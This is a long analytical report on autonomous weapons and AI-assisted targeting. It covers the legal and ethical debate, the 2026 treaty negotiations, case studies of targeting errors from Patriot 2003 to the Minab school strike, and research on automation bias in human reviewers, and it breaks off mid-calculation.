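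A truck may be military by nature, if it belongs to an army, or by use, if a civilian driver is carrying ammunition. Army paint is good evidence of the first but little help in identifying the second. A school is even harder to classify because the law presumes it is civilian, and the facts that could overturn that presumption are mostly about the people inside. Sandbags and parked armoured vehicles would be strong evidence of military use, but their absence would not be evidence against it.

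A person with a rifle is the most variable case. In a war between uniformed armies, clothing may be enough to identify a combatant. Where many civilians carry weapons, carrying a rifle is weak evidence, and the best visual evidence is what the person does with it. Someone who aims at soldiers is probably taking part in the fighting, but a shopkeeper aiming at looters may look the same if soldiers are standing behind the looters.

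### The case against

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey set out an influential version of the critics' argument in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that sensors could detect a human but not whether that human was a combatant. In his view, programmers could not write the distinction into software either, because the treaty defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He added that even with perfect sensors, a machine would lack the situational awareness and common sense that people use to interpret what they see.

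The first part of this argument is weaker now than it was in 2012. Vision models have become far better at recognising clothing, weapons and postures, and they learn from examples, so nobody has to write out a definition. But examples don't help when the image doesn't show the fact that makes someone a combatant.

Sharkey's point about common sense has held up better. In the 2026 test of what pictures imply, the best model did far worse than people on questions about social situations. It was a large general-purpose model, and a small drone usually has to run a much smaller one. Models are improving quickly on such tests, so this is evidence about current weapons, not about what machines could ever do.

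The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different objection, which does not depend on accuracy. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they violate a requirement to respect the humanity of our enemies. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, similarly wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to kill, even if it is more accurate than people. On this view, a human has to decide each case afresh, even if the classifier is perfect.

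### The case for

Defenders reply that critics have misread the rule. Wood argues that distinction governs attacks, which are carried out by people. An autonomous weapon only executes a process, much as a shell follows the path set by its firing position. Lawfulness depends on whether the person who launches the weapon directs it at a military objective and takes the required precautions. A weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer may be lawful in a desert with no bulldozers but unlawful beside a building site. Even there, its use could be lawful if destroying the tanks mattered enough and no better weapon was available.

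Many autonomous weapons have targets that are easy to recognise. Some shoot down incoming missiles, as automatic naval guns have done for decades, and others home in on military radar or armoured vehicles. Wood concludes that distinction is largely a matter of object recognition for most targets of this kind and for uniformed soldiers.

Wood accepts that it is practically impossible for machines to identify fighters without uniforms on sight while nobody is fighting, but points out that it is impossible for human soldiers too. Both have to hold fire until someone does something hostile. A cautious program would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were participating in the fighting. It would miss most lookouts and couriers, which would make the weapon less useful, and commanders might be tempted to lower the threshold of evidence.

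Wood's hardest example is an enemy command centre in a city, with 5 to 10 civilians among the staff and a few dozen office workers next door. An attacker can drop a precise bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well. The drone would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephones for pistols, and the attacker would expect it to kill three to five civilians. In this example, the target is valuable enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to choose the drone.

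One can object that the two deaths are different, because the bomb, which can't distinguish between people, kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, while the drone selects the cleaner and shoots him. Wood answers that in both cases the commander is attacking the command centre, and that only the commander could commit a violation, since the drone is not an agent.

The comparison favours the autonomous drone only because the sole alternative is a bomb. If the army could send a drone whose operator looked at each person before firing, killing one civilian instead of three to five, the duty to minimise harm would count against the autonomous drone. The autonomous drone must also stay inside the building. It wrongly shoots roughly half of the civilians it meets, so if it strayed into the office next door during working hours, it could kill more people than the bomb.

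Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics tend to compare these weapons with an imagined person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes angry, and decades of psychological research show that such conditions badly distort judgement. Heller also argues that the law requires less human understanding than critics suppose, and that soldiers often lack the understanding it does require. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

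Machines should be compared with real soldiers if the concern is the number of wrongful deaths. This requires error rates for both in the same conditions, but few such figures exist. The one published comparison for Project Maven favoured human analysts, although it is old and concerned identifying objects. The pattern of errors also matters, because frightened soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of a weapon running the same model may all mistake the same farm tool for a rifle.

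### Permitting some targets and not others

Between a ban and case-by-case permission lies the idea of allowing autonomous weapons only for certain targets and settings. The ICRC has proposed this since 2021, so it is a critic of such weapons but does not want to ban all of them. Its position has three parts:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
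- a ban on using autonomous weapons against people
- limits on all others, for example to objects that are military by nature, to places without civilians, and to a restricted area and length of time, with a human supervisor who can intervene

These limits match the differences between the legal tests quite closely. An object's status is most visible when it is military by nature. Excluding civilians from the area reduces the harm from errors, and a short mission leaves less time for the facts to change. The ban on targeting people removes the need to judge whether someone is participating in hostilities, surrendering or incapacitated, except for the crews of vehicles and ships.

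A drawback of the ban is that it would also cover easy cases, such as uniformed soldiers attacking across open ground with no civilians nearby. Wood would permit a sufficiently reliable weapon to fire at them. A supporter of the ban could answer that a weapon built for that setting will also operate in a village, and that a rule about the type of target is easier to check than one about circumstances. The ICRC's reasons are also partly ethical, so accuracy alone would not persuade it to drop the ban.

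### Where the two sides part

Hardly anyone disputes that a machine can detect an incoming missile, or that a photograph can't show what an army plans to do with a school. The disagreement is mostly about cases in between, such as whether a weapon can recognise a rifle at 500 metres or a surrender through smoke. Researchers could settle many of these cases with tests under realistic conditions, including scenes that look like surrender or an attack but are not.

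Tests can't settle what the law requires, because that depends partly on what counts as an attack. If an attack is a single human act at the moment of launch, a few mistaken shootings inside a military headquarters can count as incidental harm. If each choice of a person to shoot is a separate attack, the presumption of civilian status should apply to each person. Wood defends the first reading, but it also supports the critics' demands for limits, because it requires the commander to do all the verifying before launch. The longer and more widely a weapon searches, the less anyone can verify in advance. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons without limits on time and area could pose grave risks.

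The remaining dispute is about what a human must decide before a weapon kills someone. Heller argues that a weapon never decides to kill, because the people who chose its target categories have already decided. Heyns wanted a human to decide about each person. If a weapon fires at a man because he matches the category "armed enemy", they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a human made the decision that matters.

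### The rules in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of war applies to them. The US Defense Department also has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each target.

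The 2023 directive requires realistic testing and legal review. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Autonomous weapons can be exempt only if their targets are objects rather than people, so the directive, like the ICRC, treats targeting people as more serious. However, it does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the ICRC's proposal would.

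States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for binding rules by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Three days later, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

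Many countries supported some form of international control. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. By then Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had drafted a mandate to negotiate a treaty text by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

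The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions.

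*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account of the drafting is specific. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

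Under the final text, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

An earlier draft would have had the new text mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". The experts will probably have to decide again how far to go beyond existing law. Wood and the critics disagree on a similar question, whether the present tests are enough if commanders apply them properly or whether machines need limits of their own. Because the group works by consensus, any country can block a binding answer. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for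 the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties.

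## What do documented targeting errors show?

Few targeting errors have a public record detailed enough to show where the mistake arose. In four of the best-known cases, software had classified, scored or listed the target. In a fifth, the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, people misread the video themselves, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Case | Software's output | What was there | Closest failure | Evidence |
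|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | "Missile" | A British jet and, ten days later, an American one | Wrong cue; in the second case, a false radar track | Official inquiries |
| Barisha, 2019 | A detected vehicle | Farm workers, according to the survivor | Right label, wrong inference | Disputed by the US military |
| Lavender, from 2023 | A score for suspected militants | Some police, rescue workers and relatives of militants, according to officers | All three | Anonymous testimony, which the army denies |
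| Minab, 2026 | A recommended military target | A primary school | Wrong label | Strong for the outdated record, weaker for the software's role |
| Kabul, 2021 | None | An aid worker and his family | Similar mistakes by people | Admitted by the US military |

### Patriot batteries, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

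The software worked from the aircraft's track, a series of positions and speeds, rather than an image. It compared the track with built-in criteria for how anti-radiation missiles fly. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that these criteria were too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an automatic radio challenge, to which friendly aircraft should reply with a code. The board thought its equipment had probably broken down. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they were still waiting for the equipment that would have linked them to other units.

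This error is closest to a wrong cue, although engineers wrote the criteria by hand. A fast descent towards the battery accompanies an attack, but aircraft also descend when they are about to land nearby. Radio silence is also an unreliable sign of a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter is silent too.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several Patriot radars close together interfered with one another. The missiles launched at this false track hit the jet instead. None of the three failures quite fits this case, because the error arose in sensing rather than in labelling a real object.

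The rate of these errors depends on whether they are measured against flights or engagements. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because there were far fewer Iraqi missiles than coalition flights. The board also found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

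### A vehicle in Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Project Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

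Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends had just finished a day's work at an olive press and that they were giving him a lift. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the error was in what was inferred from the detection. An accuracy test would count the detection as a notable success. But a vehicle near a raid may carry enemy reinforcements or labourers on their way home, and detecting it does not show which.

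Maven therefore contributed to the error by bringing the vehicle to the commander's attention. Without the detection, the three men might well have got home. But the software did not necessarily cause the wrong inference, because a human lookout could have spotted the same vehicle and the commander could have made the same decision. A detector that misses fewer objects gives people more decisions of this kind to make, often in a hurry.

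Some parts of this story are better established than others. Maven's involvement became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, and the evidence for it is her reporting. The military has rejected the claim about the men's status, which is based on the survivor's testimony and NPR's investigation.

### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

A single strike is not enough to tell whether Maven made such errors more or less common. Shabibi looked for a wider effect in Somalia, where US forces had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab for over a decade. Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, after its developers trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Civilian harm from US operations rose after Maven arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

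That counts against the claim that Maven made strikes safer from the start. It is much weaker evidence that Maven made them more dangerous, because the rules had also changed and the number of strikes had grown. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which gave commanders more freedom to attack. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

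Suppose one strike in ten harms a civilian, whatever tools the military uses. Going from 35 strikes a year to 63 would then raise expected harmful strikes by 80%, from 3.5 to 6.3, with no change in accuracy. Comparing harm per strike would correct for the number of strikes but not for looser rules, which can also lead commanders to attack where civilians are more likely to be present. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time.

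The date of Maven's arrival is also a poor guide to when it was used. Troops in Somalia at first disconnected the algorithms, so some of the strikes after it arrived probably did not involve AI. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to know which strikes relied on it and compare them with others conducted under the same rules. The number of US strikes its algorithms aided is still classified. Without that information, the rise in harm can't establish whether Maven made strikes more or less harmful.

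### Lavender and the word "operative"

Scoring people for membership of an armed group involves a much larger claim than marking a vehicle, as Maven's detector did. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system that scored people this way, called Lavender, in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023 it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

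The officers said the system learned from data on people the army already considered militants, then looked for others with similar characteristics. Abraham quotes possible characteristics from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. These cues are plausible in peacetime, but in a war that drives most of the population from their homes, nearly everyone changes address and many people share or replace phones. If Lavender used such cues, its inputs would have undergone a severe distribution shift as soon as the bombing began.

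An officer who had worked with the army's data scientists said that the label "Hamas operative" was also applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers under that label. A model trained on those labels would learn to give high scores to other rescue workers. Officers said that the system wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In the phone cases, the link between the phone and the militant had been correct but was out of date.

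The army reportedly approved wide use of the lists after a manual check of several hundred names found an error rate of about 10%. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly identified. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so this would be fewer than two in every thousand non-militants.

The 10% error rate depends on what counted as correct. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition of an operative as the training data, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification, and the true error rate would be higher. Lawyers also disagree about whether membership of an armed group is enough to make someone a lawful target, so a correct identification would not establish that the person was one. Officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

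The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on known members of armed groups, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts agree that a system existed but conflict on whether it predicted membership. The six officers claimed direct experience and described specific faults, which counts in favour of their version. The Guardian published their testimony at the same time but had received it from Abraham, so its report was not independent confirmation. The newspaper later reported on a 2023 talk in which a Unit 8200 official described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas by their similarity to known ones. That makes a blanket denial harder to accept, but it does not confirm the 37,000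 names or the 10% figure. The claim that Lavender combined all three failures is plausible but unproven.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile struck the school steps at about 11:16. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later. Staff had just started calling parents to collect their children because war had broken out. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area.

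Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike range from 156 to 182. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175, a figure repeated in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 that month, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The highest total, 182 (168 children and 14 teachers), comes from Iranian state media, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

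In April the Minab prosecutor revised the official death toll from 168 to 156. The new total was 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same two numbers, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The later counts deserve more weight because they followed months of identification, and Airwars looked for independent sources for the names on the prosecutor's list. That list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

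The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the base, and that by 2017 it had a play area. The Washington Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the IRGC's navy, but such ties would not make it a lawful target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) found nothing to suggest that anyone was using the building for military purposes.

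The US military's records still listed the building in Minab as a military site, though the exact entry is uncertain. One person told the Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. EconoTimes, drawing on Bloomberg, describes the entry as an IRGC facility. In all these versions the label was wrong, probably because it was out of date.

In this case, the camera could show what people used the building for, which a camera often can't do. The walls, the entrances and the playground were all visible from above, so neither the sensor nor the difficulty of recognising a school explains the error.

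### The note from 2019

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Other people reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

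That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each site has a number, and a particular agency is responsible for keeping its information current. For the school, this was probably either the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, or the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person who described the process to the Post. The number of targets may have overwhelmed Central Command's analysts.

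In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. Software might well have detected the new walls, but a person already had, and the information went no further. A better detector would have failed in the same way if its output had gone into the same unconnected tool.

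### Old data, or too much trust in Maven?

Early accounts of the Minab strike blamed people and old data. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible, and officials attributed the strike to a kind of human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. They said the base was a fixed target, which analysts would have chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

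At the time, the Post's sources said the military had used the Maven Smart System in planning for Iran, but the paper could not establish whether the system had a role at the school. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that it had, since the site had probably been on a list for years.

In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, which the Pentagon has not released. It confirmed the outdated record and the neglected satellite images, and added over-reliance on Maven as a cause. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven recommended the school's site, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, reports that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent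 intelligence about possible targets.

Palantir, which built the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. According to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's report, the company also said there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Palantir's reply does not contradict the investigators. If Maven was never meant to check the age of a record, the staff who counted on it to do so were relying on a check that did not exist.

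Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that people repeatedly ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab. The Asser Institute likewise states that platforms of this kind can flag the age of their data. CNN's account conflicts with Bloomberg's, in which people took the absence of a warning as reassurance, unless perhaps the warnings appeared in one program while the staff were looking at another. Only the unreleased findings could settle which happened, or whether both did.

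In the second version, an officer who sees both a database entry and a recommendation computed from it may wrongly think that two independent sources agree. Suppose that 1% of the records behind the first day's 1,000 or so targets were out of date, making ten wrong targets. A fresh look at each site that caught nine out of ten outdated records would leave one wrong target. Computing a recommendation from the same records would leave all ten.

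The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, according to Bloomberg's sources, as Калинин reports. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist from these teams reviewed the site before the strike. Target vetting, a separate procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school.

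The outdated record is the best-established part of the explanation, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources and anyone can compare the satellite images. The claim about over-reliance on Maven comes from unnamed participants in an unpublished review. It is credible because they had seen the evidence, but it is hard to say how much difference the software made, since an officer working from a printed list with the same entry could have approved the same strike. Maven clearly did speed up work on target lists, from hours to minutes, which left less time for someone to look at a recent photograph.

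### Kabul, 2021

People can make very similar mistakes without a classifier. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike alongside Minab and the 2015 US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

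The target in Kabul was a white Toyota Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. US intelligence had warned that Islamic State might use a white Corolla in an attack, although it was one of the most common cars in the city. Military personnel followed Ahmadi by drone for about eight hours. They mistook a place he visited for a militant hideout and the containers of water he loaded into the car for explosives.

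The car model was a wrong cue because it was associated with the suspected attacker but did not identify him. The containers were a case of right label, wrong inference, because the objects were containers but did not hold explosives. Each observation seemed to support the last, although all depended on the initial suspicion. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, later blamed confirmation bias, errors in carrying out the strike, and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war.

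The Kabul strike is in one respect the most firmly established of these errors, because the US military admitted it. Officials first said the strike had prevented an attack on the airport. The New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from interviews and security-camera footage, and the Pentagon acknowledged the mistake less than three weeks after the strike. This reversal is a reason not to treat the military's rejection of Barakat's claim as decisive, though it doesn't show that the rejection was wrong.

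Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports his warning that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. The same article recalls that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Removing AI from targeting would therefore not eliminate these failures, but this case does not show whether adding AI makes them more frequent.

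### What secrecy hides

Answering that question would require counting errors with and without AI, which the public record does not allow. Investigators submitted their findings on Minab to Central Command in April 2026, according to a CNN report on KEYT. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years, but Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased.

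The known cases are also an unusual sample. Minab became a major story because the victims were schoolchildren whose families could name them, and Kabul did because reporters could reach the scene and find camera footage. A mistaken strike on three men in a remote area may leave only one witness, as in Barisha, or none. The public would also probably never hear of a success, such as Maven prompting an officer to remove a school from a target list.

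Some of the missing information may not exist. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. When Airwars investigated one of the deaths, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If commanders keep no record of which strikes relied on the software, nobody could compare the software's errors with those of people working without it, even if the military released every investigation.

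## Do human reviewers catch these errors?

Human approval prevents a targeting error only if the reviewer notices it. Armed forces often answer worries about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves each strike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* notes that the commander of US Central Command has said humans make the final decisions in the Iran war.

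### The fail-safe argument

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, begin with an altered photograph of a bus that a network labelled "ostrich". They argue that a person would never make this mistake, because the changes that mislead the network hardly affect what people see, and that a human operator can therefore act as a "fail-safe".

Human reviewers can catch a machine's errors even if they are no more accurate than the machine, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who misjudges one target in ten, whether or not the software was right, would let through only two of the 20. The same reviewer would also reject 98 of the 980 correct targets, so the extra safety comes with a military disadvantage.

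For this to work in practice, the reviewer must

- see the evidence and not only the label
- have time to examine it
- have information that does not share the machine's error
- be willing to overrule the machine.

### Seeing more than the label

When a classifier labels a bus "ostrich", the error is unusually easy to catch because the label is absurd. It is also fairly harmless, since weapons don't target ostriches. A military label such as "troop carrier" would be dangerous, and a reviewer couldn't reject it at a glance because armies do move soldiers by bus.

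Reviewers also often have much worse evidence than a clear photograph. A pickup truck that covers 17 by 7 pixels is a smudge to a person too. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was working from a radar track and couldn't see the jet. A reviewer who sees only what the software has flagged can reject false alarms but can't notice what it missed.

### One target every three minutes

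O'Connor reports that the number of targets struck had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month of the Iran war, an average of one every 3.3 minutes. Each target could have received more than 3.3 minutes of review, because many officers work at once and analysts had chosen many fixed targets before the war. Half an hour of one officer's time for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which a large military could cover with about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts.

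However, militaries adopt these systems partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an assessment of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Most of the 2,000 were presumably not there to check targets, but some might have noticed an error.

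Witnesses also discussed speed on 16 September 2026, when a human rights body of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had already argued in a June briefing for UN talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that faster targeting leaves too little time to verify targets. Carnegie's Steven Feldstein later told Newsweek that militaries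 use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

The concern is reasonable, but the testimony is informed opinion, and no serving commander or software company was on the witness list. Measuring the problem would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many errors they missed. The best-known figure, the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reported spending on names from Lavender, is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried decisions are probably wrong, citing later reporting in The Washington Post.

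When time is very short, a reviewer may add very little. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the system has already classified. It warns that the click "may also become a ritual". The claim that people don't fall for altered pictures is also weaker under these conditions, because such pictures can mislead people who see them only very briefly. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions in which militaries most want autonomy.

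### A second source that can disagree

A reviewer with plenty of time can still repeat the machine's error if both rely on the same record, as probably happened at Minab. In July 2026, US House members from both parties proposed a bill that would partly address this problem. It would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

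This would help if the second source were a recent photograph or a person who knows the place. But people had entered much of the US target database by hand, so an officer might count it as a non-AI source even where Maven had drawn on the same entries. A second source is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong, and whether AI produced it matters much less.

### Will people overrule the machine?

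Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment on both, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Each participant classified ten aircraft as belonging to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the shape of the wings and tail, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide on each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

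Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. The 16% estimate is uncertain, though, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

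These rates combine good and bad changes, so they don't measure errors. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds and had little AI background, only about half of the changes they made after AI advice were improvements, so the advice did not help them overall. Among those who had done badly but had the most AI background, the share was nearly 70%.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, using only rounds in which a careful viewer could check the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed an estimated 8.3% of their answers to match it, compared with 18.2% for the other group. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or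 wrong.

The difference is encouraging, but training may not fully explain it. The comparison group scored only 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two options, while the cadets scored 77%. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as the year of the survey.

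Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably far too high. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect

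236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

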